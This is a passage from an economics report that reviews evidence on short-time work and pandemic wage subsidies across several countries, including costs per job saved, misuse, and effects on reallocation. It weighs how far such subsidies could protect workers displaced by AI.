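Brinkmann and colleagues studied whether a longer entitlement helps, using a change that firms could not have planned for. On 25 November 2012 the German labour minister ruled out any extension of Kurzarbeit, the country's short-time work scheme, but on 7 December she doubled the maximum from 6 months to 12. A firm that had started in July was still on the scheme and could continue into the next year, whereas a firm that had started in May had used up its six months by the end of October.

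The researchers compared firms that started on either side of the cutoff. They left out firms that started in June, whose eligibility was unclear, and used firms from 2011 to adjust for seasonal differences. A year after starting, the chance that a worker had a job anywhere differed by only 0.3 percentage points between the two groups (standard error 1 point), so an effect larger than about 2 points in either direction is unlikely.

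With the longer entitlement, workers were 2.8 percentage points more likely to still be at their original firm, but the standard error was 3 points, so the true effect could be zero or as much as 8 or 9 points. Total employment did not rise, so any gain came from workers who would otherwise have moved to another employer.

Over four years, wages grew by up to 5.9 percentage points more for workers in firms with the longer entitlement than for those in firms without it. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute the gap to firms whose support ran out, which they say held down pay to keep their staff. When firms are grouped by industry, region and size, the groups that held down wages more kept more jobs. The extra six months of subsidy left workers better off mostly by protecting their pay, as their jobs were not at stake.

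The researchers also followed firms that used up their entitlement at any time between 2009 and 2021. These firms began to shrink faster when the subsidy ended, as more people left. Almost all of the additional leavers moved straight to another employer. The chance of becoming unemployed rose by less than 0.4 percentage points, even in areas with high unemployment.

### Why the results differ

| Country | Which firms the researchers compared | Effect on jobs | After the subsidy ended |
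|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Eligible and ineligible | Large gain | Gain disappeared |
| Switzerland | Approved and refused | Gain | Gain lasted over four years |
| France | In areas with high and low approval rates | Gain only where revenue fell most | Gain lasted at least two years |
| Germany | Entitled to 12 months and to 6 | None found | Higher pay |

Unlike the other three studies, the German study measures the effect of additional months of support, not of the scheme as a whole, because all its firms had at least six months. The first six months could save many jobs even if another six saved none.

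Differences in how countries set pay probably also matter. A firm can avoid dismissing people by paying them less, but in Italy national agreements fix minimum pay for almost every private-sector employee, from manual workers to managers. Giupponi and Landais found very few year-on-year cuts in hourly pay there. German employers have more room to negotiate with their own staff. In a stylised model by Brinkmann and colleagues, employment at firms with long and short entitlements differed by about 1 percentage point when all firms could cut pay by agreement, and by almost 10 points when 5% of firms could not cut pay in a given period.

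The model suggests that a subsidy would save more jobs in countries where pay is rigid. Cutting pay instead would do little to protect jobs from AI, because the cut would have to be permanent.

A third reason is access to cash. Giupponi and Landais found that CIGS raised the chance of surviving another year by about 17% among Italian firms with little cash before the crisis, but they found no significant effect among firms with more cash. Some of the jobs that short-time work saves are therefore in firms that would otherwise have failed. Firms whose costs have fallen because of AI are unlikely to benefit in this way.

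The length of the downturn probably explains much of the contrast between Italy and Switzerland. Italian firms at first expected a short crisis, according to a central bank survey, but the European debt crisis then brought a second recession. When the subsidy ended, firms still did not need the workers whom CIGS had kept on. Cahuc also names the longer Italian recession as a possible cause.

### Comparisons between countries

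Firm-level studies cannot show whether short-time work subsidies raise a country's total employment, because some of the jobs saved may come at the expense of jobs elsewhere. Researchers have therefore also compared countries that used short-time work heavily in 2008–2009 with countries that used it little.

In these studies, as Cahuc summarises them, unemployment was roughly one percentage point lower when the use of short-time work was one point higher. The largest effects were in Germany and Japan, where short-time work preserved 0.7% to 0.8% of jobs. The European Commission's review, *Job retention schemes in perspective* (2025), gives an estimate of 300,000 to 400,000 German jobs saved in 2009, about the same share.

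In *Short-Time Work Benefits Revisited*, Boeri and Bruecker (2011) also found that the schemes reduced job losses, but they saved fewer jobs than the full-time equivalent of the hours they paid for. Some of the money must therefore have gone to firms that would have kept their staff anyway. Germany's rise in unemployment was also mild because employers drew down overtime that workers had saved in working-time accounts, and because wages had grown slowly for years beforehand.

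Hijzen and Martin followed the effect into the recovery and found that countries that kept using short-time work once output was growing again created fewer jobs. They estimate that by the end of 2010 the cumulative effect on employment since the start of the crisis was about −0.1% in Italy, −0.7% in Germany and −1.5% in Japan. Firms with staff on short hours can meet new orders by lengthening those hours before they recruit, which would shrink the gain in jobs but not turn it into a loss. A loss would need another cause, such as growing firms failing to find workers because other firms were holding on to them.

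These comparisons cover a few countries over a few years, and governments expanded their schemes because their economies were in trouble. The researchers tried to deal with the second problem by using a country's past reliance on short-time work to predict its use in the crisis. But countries that have long relied on it may differ in other ways, such as having strict dismissal laws.

A newer comparison by economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), *The Welfare Implications of Job Retention Schemes* (Bluedorn, Mondragon and colleagues, 2026), follows individual workers using surveys from 12 European countries between 2003 and 2018. In recessions, workers were 1.2 percentage points less likely to become unemployed in countries that spent more than the median on job retention, after allowing for general differences between countries. This is a sizeable gap, since about 4% of workers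 in the sample lost their jobs in a normal year.

Low-paid workers gained most from retention spending. In countries that spent little on it, recessions widened the gap in job loss between workers at the 25th and 75th percentiles of pay by 2.1 percentage points. High spending more than offset that increase.

Bluedorn and colleagues present this as an association, not proof of cause. Their measure of retention spending also combines short-time work with workplace training, apprenticeships and the cost of administering benefits, so it cannot show which of them protected workers.

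### Who is left out

The schemes protect permanent employees far better than other workers. In Italy, CIGS raised the number of permanent employees in the firms that used it by about 54% and cut the number on fixed-term contracts by about 31%. Both groups could join after 90 days in the job, but firms had less reason to put temporary staff on the scheme because they could let those contracts expire. If a firm dismissed a permanent employee, a court could order it to take the person back.

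In comparisons between countries, too, only permanent workers benefited. In a survey of about 25,000 European firms, those that used short-time work were less likely to lay off permanent staff after a fall in demand, but no less likely to lay off temporary staff. To qualify, workers in most countries also need a record of social insurance contributions, which rules out many recent starters. Several governments relaxed these rules during the pandemic.

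This limits what a similar subsidy could do about AI, since the clearest declines in employment so far are among young people. Even those who find work often start on one-year contracts, and firms have the least reason to keep them.

### What dismissal costs a worker

Whether retained workers are better off depends on what would have happened to them otherwise. For a first indication, Bluedorn and colleagues looked at about 2,100 people in the 12-country surveys who had a job one year, were unemployed the next and were back in work the year after. They earned about 34% less on average than before, while the earnings of people who stayed in employment throughout rose about 7%.

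The loss was about 28% for those who returned to the same broad occupation and about 42% for those who changed. AI may push more people into the second group, because a claims clerk replaced by software will find that other insurers have bought it too. People who changed occupation without first losing their job did slightly better than those who stayed in theirs. They presumably moved because they had found better jobs, so the figures do not show that everyone could do the same.

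These figures cover only the first year back in work and leave out people who never found another job. They also don't separate the effect of losing a job from differences between people who lose jobs and people who don't. But the losses seem to last. A German study by Tilly and Niedermayer found that laid-off workers lost earnings over the long term, with the largest losses among those who had the most experience and had been with their employer longest.

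### Retained and laid-off workers in Italy

Giupponi and Landais compared workers whose firms put them on CIGS with two groups of similar workers from firms that could not use the scheme. The first group was workers at those firms, most of whom kept their jobs, and the second was workers those firms had laid off. The researchers matched workers by age, sex, job type, industry, and several years of earnings and employment.

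CIGS worked as income insurance in the year of the subsidy. Workers on the scheme lost about 25% of their hours but only 18% of their income, because the subsidy replaced part of their lost pay. As a share of previous earnings, their income was about 18 percentage points higher than that of laid-off workers.

Most of that advantage then disappeared. In the year after the subsidy ended, the share of CIGS workers who were employed fell by about 20 percentage points. Two years after it ended, their income including benefits was 65% to 70% of its level before the subsidy, and only slightly higher than that of workers laid off at the start.

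The effect on workers depended heavily on how productive their firm was. After three years, workers from less productive firms had no better employment or earnings than people laid off from similar firms, while those from more productive firms did significantly better than their laid-off counterparts. But the subsidy went mostly to less productive firms. Firms in the bottom quarter for productivity before the crisis were almost four times as likely to use CIGS as those in the top quarter, which also affects other firms trying to recruit.

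This comparison does not measure the effect of CIGS on a given worker. Many people on the scheme would have kept their jobs without it, so comparing them all with laid-off workers could overstate the scheme's benefit. But their firms were also in worse trouble than most, which would lower their later earnings and lead the comparison to understate the benefit. Giupponi and Landais use the two comparison groups to set limits on the effect.

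They also compared permanent staff, who were likely to go on CIGS, with temporary staff in the same firms, who were not. This comparison is not distorted by some firms being in worse shape than others. Permanent staff were more likely to stay in work while the subsidy ran, but the advantage disappeared once it ended.

### Other countries' workers

Tilly and Niedermayer found much better outcomes. Using records of people in the Nuremberg area who worked full-time in January 2009, they compared those who moved to short-time work with those who became unemployed. Nearly all the short-time workers returned to full hours with the same employer, and they had no lasting loss of earnings.

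As Cahuc points out, this is weak evidence of what short-time work achieved, because many of these people would have kept their jobs without it. Employers may also have dismissed the people they valued least and put the rest on shorter hours. And the German economy recovered quickly, so there was full-time work to return to.

In the Netherlands, Pavlopoulos and Chkalova compared workers in firms that used the short-time work scheme in 2009–2011 with workers in firms that did not, controlling for industry, size and the fall in revenue. Short-time work reduced the risk of unemployment, especially when firms cut many workers' hours by a small amount. The comparison cannot account for other reasons firms applied. For example, a manager determined to avoid layoffs might have found a way to do so without the scheme.

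In March 2009 Spain increased the payments to firms and workers on short-time work. Arranz, García-Serrano and Hernanz compared the later careers of people on the scheme with those of other workers, before and after the change. The increase made no difference to the chance of being in work a year later and reduced it after two to three years, possibly because the extra money delayed people's moves to better firms. The study shows only the effect of paying more, not of having a scheme. It also assumes that the recession would otherwise have affected both groups in the same way, which is a strong assumption because the recession was getting much worse at the time and firms on short-time work were among the most exposed.

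The evidence from Germany during the pandemic is similar. Firms that used Kurzarbeit, the German short-time work scheme, in 2020 and 2021 tended to choose workers for it who were less likely to stay. Brinkmann and colleagues found that workers on the scheme were more likely to remain with the firm than comparable coworkers, but correspondingly less likely to be working for a different one.

### When the work does not return

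Giupponi and Landais compared Italian industries and local labour markets where employment recovered after 2010 with those where it did not. CIGS seems to have saved more jobs where employment recovered, but the difference is estimated too imprecisely to be sure. Together with the fading of the subsidy's effects nationally, this suggests that subsidising shorter hours delays job losses by about a year when the work has gone permanently.

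Gehrke and Hochmuth, whose work Cahuc reviews, found that the effect of short-time work on jobs in Germany depended on the business cycle. Making the scheme more generous in the 2008–2009 recession saved up to 0.87 jobs for each additional person on it. In expansions the effect was negligible and could eventually become negative. The result for expansions is the relevant one if AI displaces workers while the economy is growing.

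The most optimistic finding for lasting shocks comes from a simulation by Bluedorn and colleagues. In their model of the British labour market, workers have skills specific to an occupation and a recession hits some occupations harder than others. Britain had no retention scheme in 2008, and unemployment rose by almost 2 percentage points. In the simulation, a scheme that halved this rise would have increased average welfare by the equivalent of 0.06% more consumption, or £15 a year for someone who spends £25,000. The gain for low-paid workers would have been more than twice that of the median worker.

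With a permanent shock, the gain fell to about 0.03%, or £7.50 a year. The subsidy then only delays the loss of most of the jobs it supports. But it lets workers look for a job in another occupation while still employed, and in the model this is worth slightly more than the subsidy costs.

The simulated scheme works much better than any real one could. The government knows exactly how much each job loses, pays that amount, and pays nothing for jobs that would survive without help. Nobody's hours change, so firms cannot claim for work that is still being done. The gain is so small that even modest spending on jobs that would have survived anyway could eliminate it.

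The result also depends on workers using the extra time to find other work. In the model, every employed worker looks for the best available occupation in every period. Most of the Germans who left when their firms' support ran out went straight to another job. Italy's scheme did not require workers to look for another job, and about a fifth of them were out of work the year after it ended.

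## What does a saved job cost?

A subsidy can save jobs and still be a poor use of public money. Economists judge this by the cost per job saved, which is public spending divided by the number of jobs that would have been lost without the subsidy. A subsidy usually saves far fewer jobs than it covers, because employers would have kept many of the workers anyway.

Suppose a short-time work scheme costs 10,000 per participant and saves 0.19 to 0.36 jobs per participant, the Swiss rate. Each saved job then costs between 28,000 (10,000/0.36) and 53,000 (10,000/0.19). If each dismissal would have cost the government 12,000 in benefits and lost tax, as in the earlier example, the net cost per saved job is 16,000 to 41,000.

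The cost per year of employment also depends on how long the job lasts. If it lasts four and a half years, as the Swiss results suggest, the gross cost is 6,000 to 12,000 per year. In Italy the extra jobs disappeared when the subsidy ended, so the same money would have paid for about one year. A job that AI has taken over is more like the Italian case.

Deadweight, the subsidy paid for jobs that were never at risk, affects the cost per job saved more than anything else. If 1,000 workers each receive 10,000 and 100 of them would otherwise have lost their jobs, the government spends 10 million, or 100,000 per job saved. Cutting the payment by a tenth would only reduce this to 90,000, even if no more jobs were lost as a result. Excluding half of the 900 workers whose jobs were safe would reduce it to 55,000.

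### Pandemic wage subsidies

The US Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) lent small firms, mostly those with fewer than 500 employees, up to ten weeks of payroll costs. The government cancelled the loan if the firm roughly maintained its staff and pay. Firms only had to state that the pandemic had substantially affected them, and 94% took a loan, according to *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022).

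Based on a comparison of firms just below and just above the 500-employee limit, a loan raised employment by 4% to 10% in mid-May 2020 and by 0% to 6% at the end of the year. If the effect faded to zero by June 2021, the $510 billion lent in 2020 preserved 1.98 million job-years, at a cost of $258,000 for each job kept for a year. Smaller firms seem to have benefited more, and allowing for this lowers the cost to $169,000.

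The average saved job paid $58,200 a year, including benefits, so only 23% to 34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The rest went to owners, creditors and suppliers. The true cost may be higher, because Autor and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on jobs after July 2020, and their figures leave out a later tax concession worth about $100 billion. Including the concession would raise the cost per saved job to roughly $200,000–$310,000.

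The Canada Emergency Wage Subsidy initially paid 75% of wages, up to a cap, to firms whose revenue had fallen by a set amount. In July and August 2020, firms whose revenue had fallen by at least 30% could still claim that rate, while those just below that threshold received much less. Smart, Kronberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Employment Effects of a Pandemic Wage Subsidy*, compared the two groups and found that the higher rate reduced job losses by about 4%. A 10% cut in the cost of labour raised employment by only about 1%.

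If that response held for all firms, the subsidy cost C$15,602 for each month of employment it saved in 2020, when the average covered employee earned C$4,545 a month. That is nearly C$200,000 a year, which Smart and colleagues revised in 2025 to more than C$185,000. Much of the extra money went to higher pay or longer hours for staff who already had jobs.

Australia's JobKeeper paid firms a flat A$1,500 a fortnight for each eligible employee, at first even for people who had earned less. Most firms qualified if their turnover had fallen by 30% or they expected it to. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *How Many Jobs Did JobKeeper Keep?* (2020) compared casual workers on either side of the one-year tenure needed to qualify. Receiving JobKeeper raised the chance of staying employed by about 20 percentage points, so roughly four in five recipients would have kept their jobs without it. The first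 six months cost A$70 billion for 3.5 million recipients, or A$20,000 each. With one job saved for every five recipients, that comes to A$100,000 per job saved.

That figure covers only six months, so a full year at the same rate would cost A$200,000. *The JobKeeper Payment* (Watson, Tervala and Sainsbury, 2022) estimated a much lower A$112,819 per job-year, based on 812,000 jobs saved over the whole programme. Borland and Hunt regard 812,000 as an upper bound, The Standard reported. The Australian Government's *Independent Evaluation of the JobKeeper Payment* (2023) accepts a range of 300,000 to 800,000 jobs. Dividing the full A$88.8 billion by those numbers gives A$111,000 to A$296,000 per job.

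| Programme | What counts as a saved job | Cost per job saved |
|---|---|---|
| US Paycheck Protection Program, 2020 loans | One job for a year | US$169,000–258,000 |
| Canada Emergency Wage Subsidy, 2020 | One job for a year, scaled up from four-week periods | C$185,000–200,000 |
| JobKeeper, first six months | One job for six months | A$100,000 |
| JobKeeper, whole programme | One job for a year | A$113,000 |

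The costs are in different currencies, so they are easier to compare as multiples of pay. Cahuc puts the US cost at 3.4 to 5 times the median annual salary. The Canadian cost was about 3.4 times the average salary of the workers covered.

### Why a subsidy for idle hours can be cheaper

A firm that has 100 employees, each paid 4,000 a month, but work for only 90 would dismiss ten without help. A 75% wage subsidy for everyone would cost 300,000 a month, or 30,000 for each job saved. Under short-time work, the firm would cut everyone's hours by a tenth and the government would replace 60% of the lost pay. This would cost 24,000 a month, or 2,400 for each job saved.

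The difference arises because a wage subsidy pays for hours employees work, whereas short-time work pays only for hours they do not work, so a busy firm has little reason to claim it. Autor and colleagues therefore recommend expanding US work-sharing schemes, which 26 states already had but few employers used during the pandemic.

Short-time work also has deadweight. *Free riding on short-time work allowances?* (Bossler, Osiander and colleagues, 2023) reports estimates for 2008–2009 that range from just over a third of the subsidy to 80%. At 80%, the cost in the example rises from 2,400 to 12,000 a month, which is three times the worker's pay and close to the cost of the Canadian subsidy.

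Cost per job saved also leaves out a programme's other aims. The US loans helped firms pay rent and suppliers, and about two-thirds of the loans' early effect on jobs at very small firms came from keeping businesses open. Autor and colleagues think Congress could not have targeted the loans much better without delaying them, because the government had no system for monitoring hours and topping up pay. Lacking such a system would be harder to excuse with AI, because governments have more time to prepare for it than for a lockdown.

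### What the government gets back

The net cost to the government depends on how firms and workers respond. Cahuc reports Giupponi and Landais's estimate that each euro Italy spent on short-time work cost the government about €1.38 in total. When a subsidy makes idle hours cheap, firms cut hours further. The government then pays for those hours too and collects less tax, and in Italy the savings from avoided unemployment were too small to offset this.

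The scheme can still be worthwhile despite costing an extra 38 cents per euro of support, because it protects workers against losing pay and may help a struggling firm survive. It is worth having if workers and firms value a euro of support at €1.38 or more, and if the same money would not do more good as unemployment benefit or loans to firms short of cash.

In Switzerland, savings on unemployment benefits may have covered almost all the spending on the subsidy. The jobs lasted after the subsidy ended, and many of the workers who kept them would otherwise have been unemployed for a long time. Neither is likely to be true of AI displacement if workers lose their jobs as soon as the payments end. The government would then pay for both the subsidy and the benefits, unless the delay helped workers find other jobs.

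A subsidy is also a transfer, so its cost to the economy is smaller than the public spending. The main loss comes from the taxes that pay for it. The Australian Government's evaluation assumes a loss of 25 cents per dollar of tax, which puts JobKeeper's cost to society at no more than A$22.4 billion, a quarter of the public spending. This estimate includes administrative costs but not the smaller loss from slowing workers' moves between firms.

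### Misuse

Short-time work relies on employers reporting hours honestly. In the German survey mentioned earlier, run by Bossler and colleagues, 17.6% of employees on the scheme reported working undeclared hours and 38.3% reported an unchanged workload. Some people may not want to report their employer, so the researchers asked only a random half directly. The other half gave a single answer that combined the sensitive question with a harmless one, such as their mother's month of birth. This hid what each person had admitted but let the researchers calculate the overall share.

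The estimates ranged from 14.3% to 22.1% for undeclared hours and from 36.1% to 42.2% for unchanged workloads, depending on the method and group. While on the scheme, 4.3% learned that they would lose their job, which is legal but defeats the scheme's purpose. *Survey during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Bossler, Fitzenberger and colleagues, 2024), a later report on the survey, gives 21% for undeclared hours and 39% for unchanged workloads.

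These shares are not fraud rates, because employees may not know exactly what their employer declared, and some may have done the same work in less time. They are still far above the 1.4% of applications in which officials suspected fraud during the financial crisis, according to the magazine Focus.

Wage subsidies avoid the problem of hidden hours but create others. Australia's evaluation of its JobKeeper subsidy puts error and fraud at 2.4% of payments, or about A$2.2 billion. A larger sum, A$8.9 billion, went legally to firms whose turnover rose.

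The US Employee Retention Credit, a pandemic tax credit for employers that kept their staff, was more open to abuse because firms could claim it years later on amended tax returns. Promoters offered to file claims for a share of the refund, and many ineligible businesses claimed the credit. The Internal Revenue Service stopped processing new claims in September 2023. Money paid on late claims is also especially likely to go to jobs that firms would have kept anyway, because a payment that arrives after the crisis cannot change whom a firm kept during it.

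Publishing the names of recipients is a cheap safeguard. Britain did so partly to encourage tip-offs, and employees could check whether their employer had claimed for them. Australia did not publish names, partly because it feared exposing firms in trouble. The evaluation of its scheme found no sign that publication had discouraged firms in other countries from applying.

### Design features that limit waste

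**Employer co-payment.** If a firm pays part of the cost of idle hours, it has a reason to claim only for workers it expects to need again. In mid-2020, employers paid on average 7% of the labour cost of idle hours, the government paid 69%, and workers bore the rest as lost pay. According to Bocconi University, Giupponi and Landais propose a higher employer contribution to attract firms willing to bear part of the cost.

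The evidence for co-payment is indirect. Data from 2008–2009 suggest that when output falls, use of short-time work rises less if firms share the cost, but Cahuc finds little research on how these contributions affect firms' behaviour. A co-payment can also deter the firms a scheme is meant to reach. Borland and Hunt (2023), in *JobKeeper*, recommend that Australia consider short-time work, but the government's evaluation rejects it, partly because dismissing workers in Australia is cheap enough that firms might not join.

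**Experience rating**, which charges heavy users more, would reduce repeated claims, which are common outside recessions. Between 2007 and 2014, firms that had used the French scheme for at least three consecutive years accounted for over 60% of the hours it paid for in normal times. The top 1% of users took more than half of all the hours. Many were large manufacturers with predictable seasonal lulls, and after 2009 they lobbied successfully for a more generous subsidy. The case for charging them more is strong, but the best evidence that such charges change employers' behaviour comes from US unemployment insurance, not short-time work.

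**Revenue tests.** A test based on past revenue excludes firms that are doing well. JobKeeper's first version failed to exclude them because it accepted forecasts. But the Canadian researchers found a cluster of firms just above the 30% threshold, which suggests that some adjusted their figures to qualify. The US required a significant revenue loss for repeat loans in 2021, and these loans appear to have saved no jobs, perhaps because the economy was already recovering.

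Such a test can also penalise firms for recovering. From July 2020, Canada's basic subsidy rate was 1.2 times the percentage fall in revenue, up to a limit. For a firm whose payroll was 40% of its earlier revenue, each extra dollar of sales could reduce the subsidy by 48 cents (1.2 × 0.4). Smart argued in *Boos for CEWS* for paying only for additional jobs, but a government would then have to estimate how many people each firm would have employed without the subsidy.

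**Time limits.** Later months of support tend to save fewer jobs. The Canberra Times reported that the e61 Institute, an Australian research group, found that JobKeeper's benefits dwindled after the first few months. Germany's six extra months of support had no measurable effect on employment, so their cost per job saved must have been very high. The Australian evaluation suggests that reviewing JobKeeper after three months, and basing eligibility on past turnover from then on, would have saved money.

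The US loans became grants only if the firm kept its staff, but in June 2020 Congress loosened the rules so that a firm could also qualify by restoring its workforce by the end of the year or showing that pandemic restrictions had made this impossible. By late 2021, borrowers had applied for forgiveness on 94% of the 2020 loans, and the government had approved virtually all of those applications.

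According to The New Daily (2021), Australia's Treasury defended the lack of any way to reclaim JobKeeper money, saying that a clawback could have weakened the programme. *Job retention schemes in perspective* found that compulsory training and bans on dismissal were associated with lower participation during the pandemic. But Cahuc reports that such conditions seemed to make no difference to take-up in 2008–2009, possibly because governments could not enforce them.

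### When the firm is profitable

Most of these tests check whether a firm is in temporary trouble, so they would exclude an insurer whose revenue grows while AI displaces its clerks. Dropping those tests would let the insurer qualify, but also every growing firm that uses AI and has no plans to cut staff.

Checking hours would also be harder. In the German survey, an unchanged workload suggested that an employer was claiming for work that had not disappeared. But a team using AI might do the same work in three days instead of five, so an inspector could not use output to tell whether its hours had really fallen.

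The subsidy must depend on named workers keeping their jobs, even though total headcount is easier to check. If the rule only required the insurer to maintain total employment, as the US loans did, the insurer could dismiss 60 clerks, hire 60 programmers and keep the money. Reclaiming the subsidy when a particular clerk loses their job would prevent this.

But it would not prevent deadweight. Suppose the insurer still needs 40 of its 100 clerks and would lose 12,000 a year on each of the other 60. It can claim a subsidy for any clerk it keeps for the year. If the subsidy is 10,000, it claims for the 40 it needs and dismisses the rest, so the government spends 400,000 and saves no jobs. If the subsidy is 13,000, it keeps all 100, and the government spends 1.3 million to save 60 jobs, or about 21,700 each. If officials could identify the 60 and subsidize only them, the cost would fall to 13,000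 each, but the insurer has an incentive to describe all 100 as at risk.

The government would have to pay again every year. A time limit would cap the total, but the jobs would end with the subsidy unless the clerks had moved to work worth at least what they cost the firm. Co-payment and experience rating don't depend on falling revenue, so they could recover money from a profitable firm, but they also make keeping a clerk more expensive. In this example, the insurer would dismiss the 60 clerks if charges reduced the value of the subsidy by more than 1,000 per clerk.

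## Do retention subsidies keep unproductive jobs alive and slow the move to better ones?

Cost per job saved doesn't include the output lost when a subsidy keeps workers from more productive jobs. If a subsidy keeps a clerk at an insurer when she would have produced more elsewhere, the economy loses the difference for as long as she stays.

Critics often call this the zombie problem, but a zombie firm is different from a zombie job. A zombie firm would close without support, yet its employees may be good at work that other firms need. A failing furniture maker may employ excellent joiners whom a growing rival would readily hire. A zombie job can exist even in a very profitable company, such as an insurer that keeps 60 surplus clerks only because the government pays for them. Officials can look for zombie firms in company accounts, but the insurer's accounts would look healthy and wouldn't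 show that the clerks were surplus.

Most of the research concerns weak firms. Firms with falling sales have the most spare hours, so they gain the most from short-time work. Their employees stay because the scheme pays them nearly as much as before, so growing firms get fewer applicants and hire fewer people. Average productivity then falls even if no firm becomes less productive. For example, if 30 of 100 workers are at firms that produce 40 an hour and the other 70 are at firms that produce 60, the average is 54. If ten more workers stay at the weaker firms, the average is 52.

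### Which Italian firms used the scheme

Giupponi and Landais tested each step of this account on CIGS, the Italian short-time work scheme. In support of the first step, the least productive quarter of firms used the scheme almost four times as much as the most productive quarter, as described earlier. This may be partly because the scheme was meant for fairly severe shocks.

The subsidy also achieved less in weaker firms, which cut hours more than other firms but kept few extra workers, and the money did not improve their chances of survival. Among the quarter of firms with the highest output per hour, each 1% cut in hours per employee went with about 4% more employees (with a standard error of almost 2 points). CIGS therefore seems to have created few lasting zombie firms, and more often to have kept people for a year in jobs that then disappeared.

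### What happened to other firms nearby

Measuring the effect on other employers is harder. CIGS was used most in the towns that the recession hit hardest, where firms would have hired less anyway. A simple comparison of towns would therefore mix the scheme's effect on hiring with the recession's.

Giupponi and Landais needed an instrument, something that predicted how much a town would use CIGS but did not depend on how badly the recession hit it. They used the eligibility rules. Before the recession, some of Italy's 611 local labour markets happened to have more workers in firms with over 15 employees and the right administrative code, and these places later had more people on the scheme. They compared places with a similar mix of industries and similar unemployment before the recession, and looked only at firms that could not use CIGS themselves.

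Where the share of workers on CIGS was one percentage point higher, employment at ineligible firms was 0.94% lower in 2010–2013, relative to 2005–2008 (standard error 0.22). Most of the gap came from lower hiring. Total factor productivity in the area (output relative to the labour and capital used) was also roughly 2% lower.

The researchers repeated the analysis for the years before the recession, when firms were not using CIGS, and found no relationship, so places with many eligible firms were probably not already in decline. The recession itself could still have hurt those places more, for reasons the controls missed. Part of the effect may also have come through customers instead of workers, because a struggling firm that survives on a subsidy keeps orders its rivals would otherwise have won.

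The productivity estimate looks too large for misallocation alone to explain. Even if the extra 1% of workers had produced nothing, output would have fallen by only about 1%.

### How large Italy's losses were

Giupponi and Landais calculate that for each job CIGS saved, employment at firms outside the scheme fell by 0.03 jobs. Cahuc also describes the effect on reallocation as clear but relatively small. But the 0.03 figure is hard to reconcile with Giupponi and Landais's other results. In a town with 10,000 workers, half of them at ineligible firms, their 0.94% estimate implies that putting another 100 people on CIGS would mean 47 fewer jobs at those firms. At a ratio of 0.03, those 100 people on the scheme would have to have saved more than 1,500 jobs. The 0.03 may describe the loss at one average firm rather than the total across all of them.

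In a model of the whole Italian labour market, where workers and employers take time to find each other, the subsidy raised employment in low-productivity firms by a little under 50% and lowered it in high-productivity firms by about 10%. Without the subsidy, unemployment during the recession would have been 1.8 percentage points higher, and total factor productivity would have been about 2% higher.

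These numbers imply much more movement between firms than a ratio of 0.03 would. Suppose 1,000 people would have had jobs without the subsidy. The figures are consistent only if about 200 of them worked at low-productivity firms. The subsidy then added almost 100 jobs at those firms and removed about 80 at high-productivity firms, so unemployment fell by roughly the difference.

The effect on total output is therefore uncertain. Without the subsidy, having about 2% fewer people in work would have reduced Italy's output by a little over 1%, if labour accounts for about two-thirds of production, but 2% higher productivity would have raised it by more. By this rough arithmetic, Italy may have produced slightly less because of the subsidy, but with more people in work and less hardship among them.

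### A German model with smaller losses

Cooper, Meyer and Schott, whose work Cahuc reviews, built a comparable model of Germany in the Great Recession. As in Italy, the least productive firms use short-time work most. Unemployment rises much less than it would have without the scheme, but for several years more productive firms find it harder to recruit and create fewer jobs. The scheme also lowers Germany's output, though almost all of the loss comes from people working shorter hours and very little from slower reallocation of workers.

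The difference between the two countries probably has several causes. Germany recovered quickly, so most people on short hours missed little by staying in the same firm for a year. German firms also bear more of the cost of idle hours than Italian firms did, which makes the scheme less attractive to firms that won't need their staff later.

The German firms that apply may also be stronger. Brinkmann and colleagues found that establishments on short-time work were larger than others and paid higher wages, which usually go with higher productivity. But their employment had been falling before they joined the scheme, so not all were doing well. The selection of firms also worsened during the pandemic.

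The German result is less reassuring for workers displaced by AI. In the model, the larger loss from shorter hours is the output lost when people stop doing work that still has value, and the smaller loss comes from delaying their move to another employer. If software has already taken over a clerk's work, sending her home for two days a week loses almost no output, but the loss from delaying her move continues for as long as she stays.

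### Who received pandemic support

Governments supported far more jobs in 2020 than in 2009, so the pandemic should have shown whether subsidies leave an economy with many zombie firms. In *Covid-19 government subsidies and their implications for pandemic labour productivity*, Bighelli, Lalinsky and Vanhala matched the accounts of firms in five EU countries with the subsidies each firm received in 2020. They counted a firm as a zombie if it had lost money for three years in a row and its workforce had not been growing fast.

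An earlier version of *Cross-country Evidence on the Allocation of COVID-19 Government Subsidies* found that zombie firms received only a small share of the subsidies in every country studied, while about a third went to the most productive fifth of firms. It also found that employment subsidies had a negligible effect on the movement of workers between firms, although more productive firms received less relative to their size. The published version (2023) is more cautious and describes the link between subsidies and firms' productivity as ambiguous across countries.

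Defining zombie firms by three years of losses misses jobs that are no longer needed at profitable firms. For example, a profitable hotel chain that claimed support for receptionists it no longer needed would count as a healthy recipient.

In *Employment dynamics across firms during COVID-19*, Calligaris, Ciminelli and colleagues (2023) used payroll records from 12 countries to examine whether workers were still moving to better firms. Many of these records do not include output, so the researchers used a firm's average wage before the crisis as a stand-in for productivity. In 2020, high-wage firms still did better on employment than low-wage ones, but by less than in 2019.

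Calligaris and colleagues suggest that the crisis and the support together weakened the movement of workers to more productive firms but did not distort it, since those firms still did better than others. They estimate that when lockdowns tightened, employment growth was 2.2 percentage points lower without a job retention scheme than with a generous one. Firms with very low productivity used the schemes less than other firms did.

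Lalinsky, Meriküll and Lopez-Garcia, in *Productivity-enhancing reallocation during the Covid-19 pandemic*, put more of the blame on the schemes. They studied 11 euro countries and measured how strongly a firm's employment growth depended on its previous-year productivity relative to other firms in its industry. Recessions often strengthen this link, because less productive firms shrink first. In their year-by-year estimates, the link became significantly stronger in four of eight countries during the Great Recession but in only one of ten during the pandemic.

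In 2020 the link tended to strengthen less where more workers were on support. It strengthened significantly in Finland and Slovakia, where only about 8% of workers were on support, but not in Croatia, France and Portugal, where support was most widespread. But the correlation across all 11 countries is only −0.34, so the share of workers on support accounts for about an eighth of the differences between countries. With so few countries, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

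Lalinsky and colleagues also found that the least productive tenth of firms were the least likely to take support. Among firms that took it, however, less productive ones received more relative to their revenue. The main estimates leave out firms that closed, so they cannot show whether subsidies kept alive firms that should have failed.

Retention subsidies may have caused less distortion in the pandemic than in Italy's recession. Lockdowns closed good and bad restaurants alike, so needing support didn't reliably show that a firm was weak. In a long recession, the firms that need help for longest are more often those with poor prospects.

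### Vacancies and the jobs people looked for

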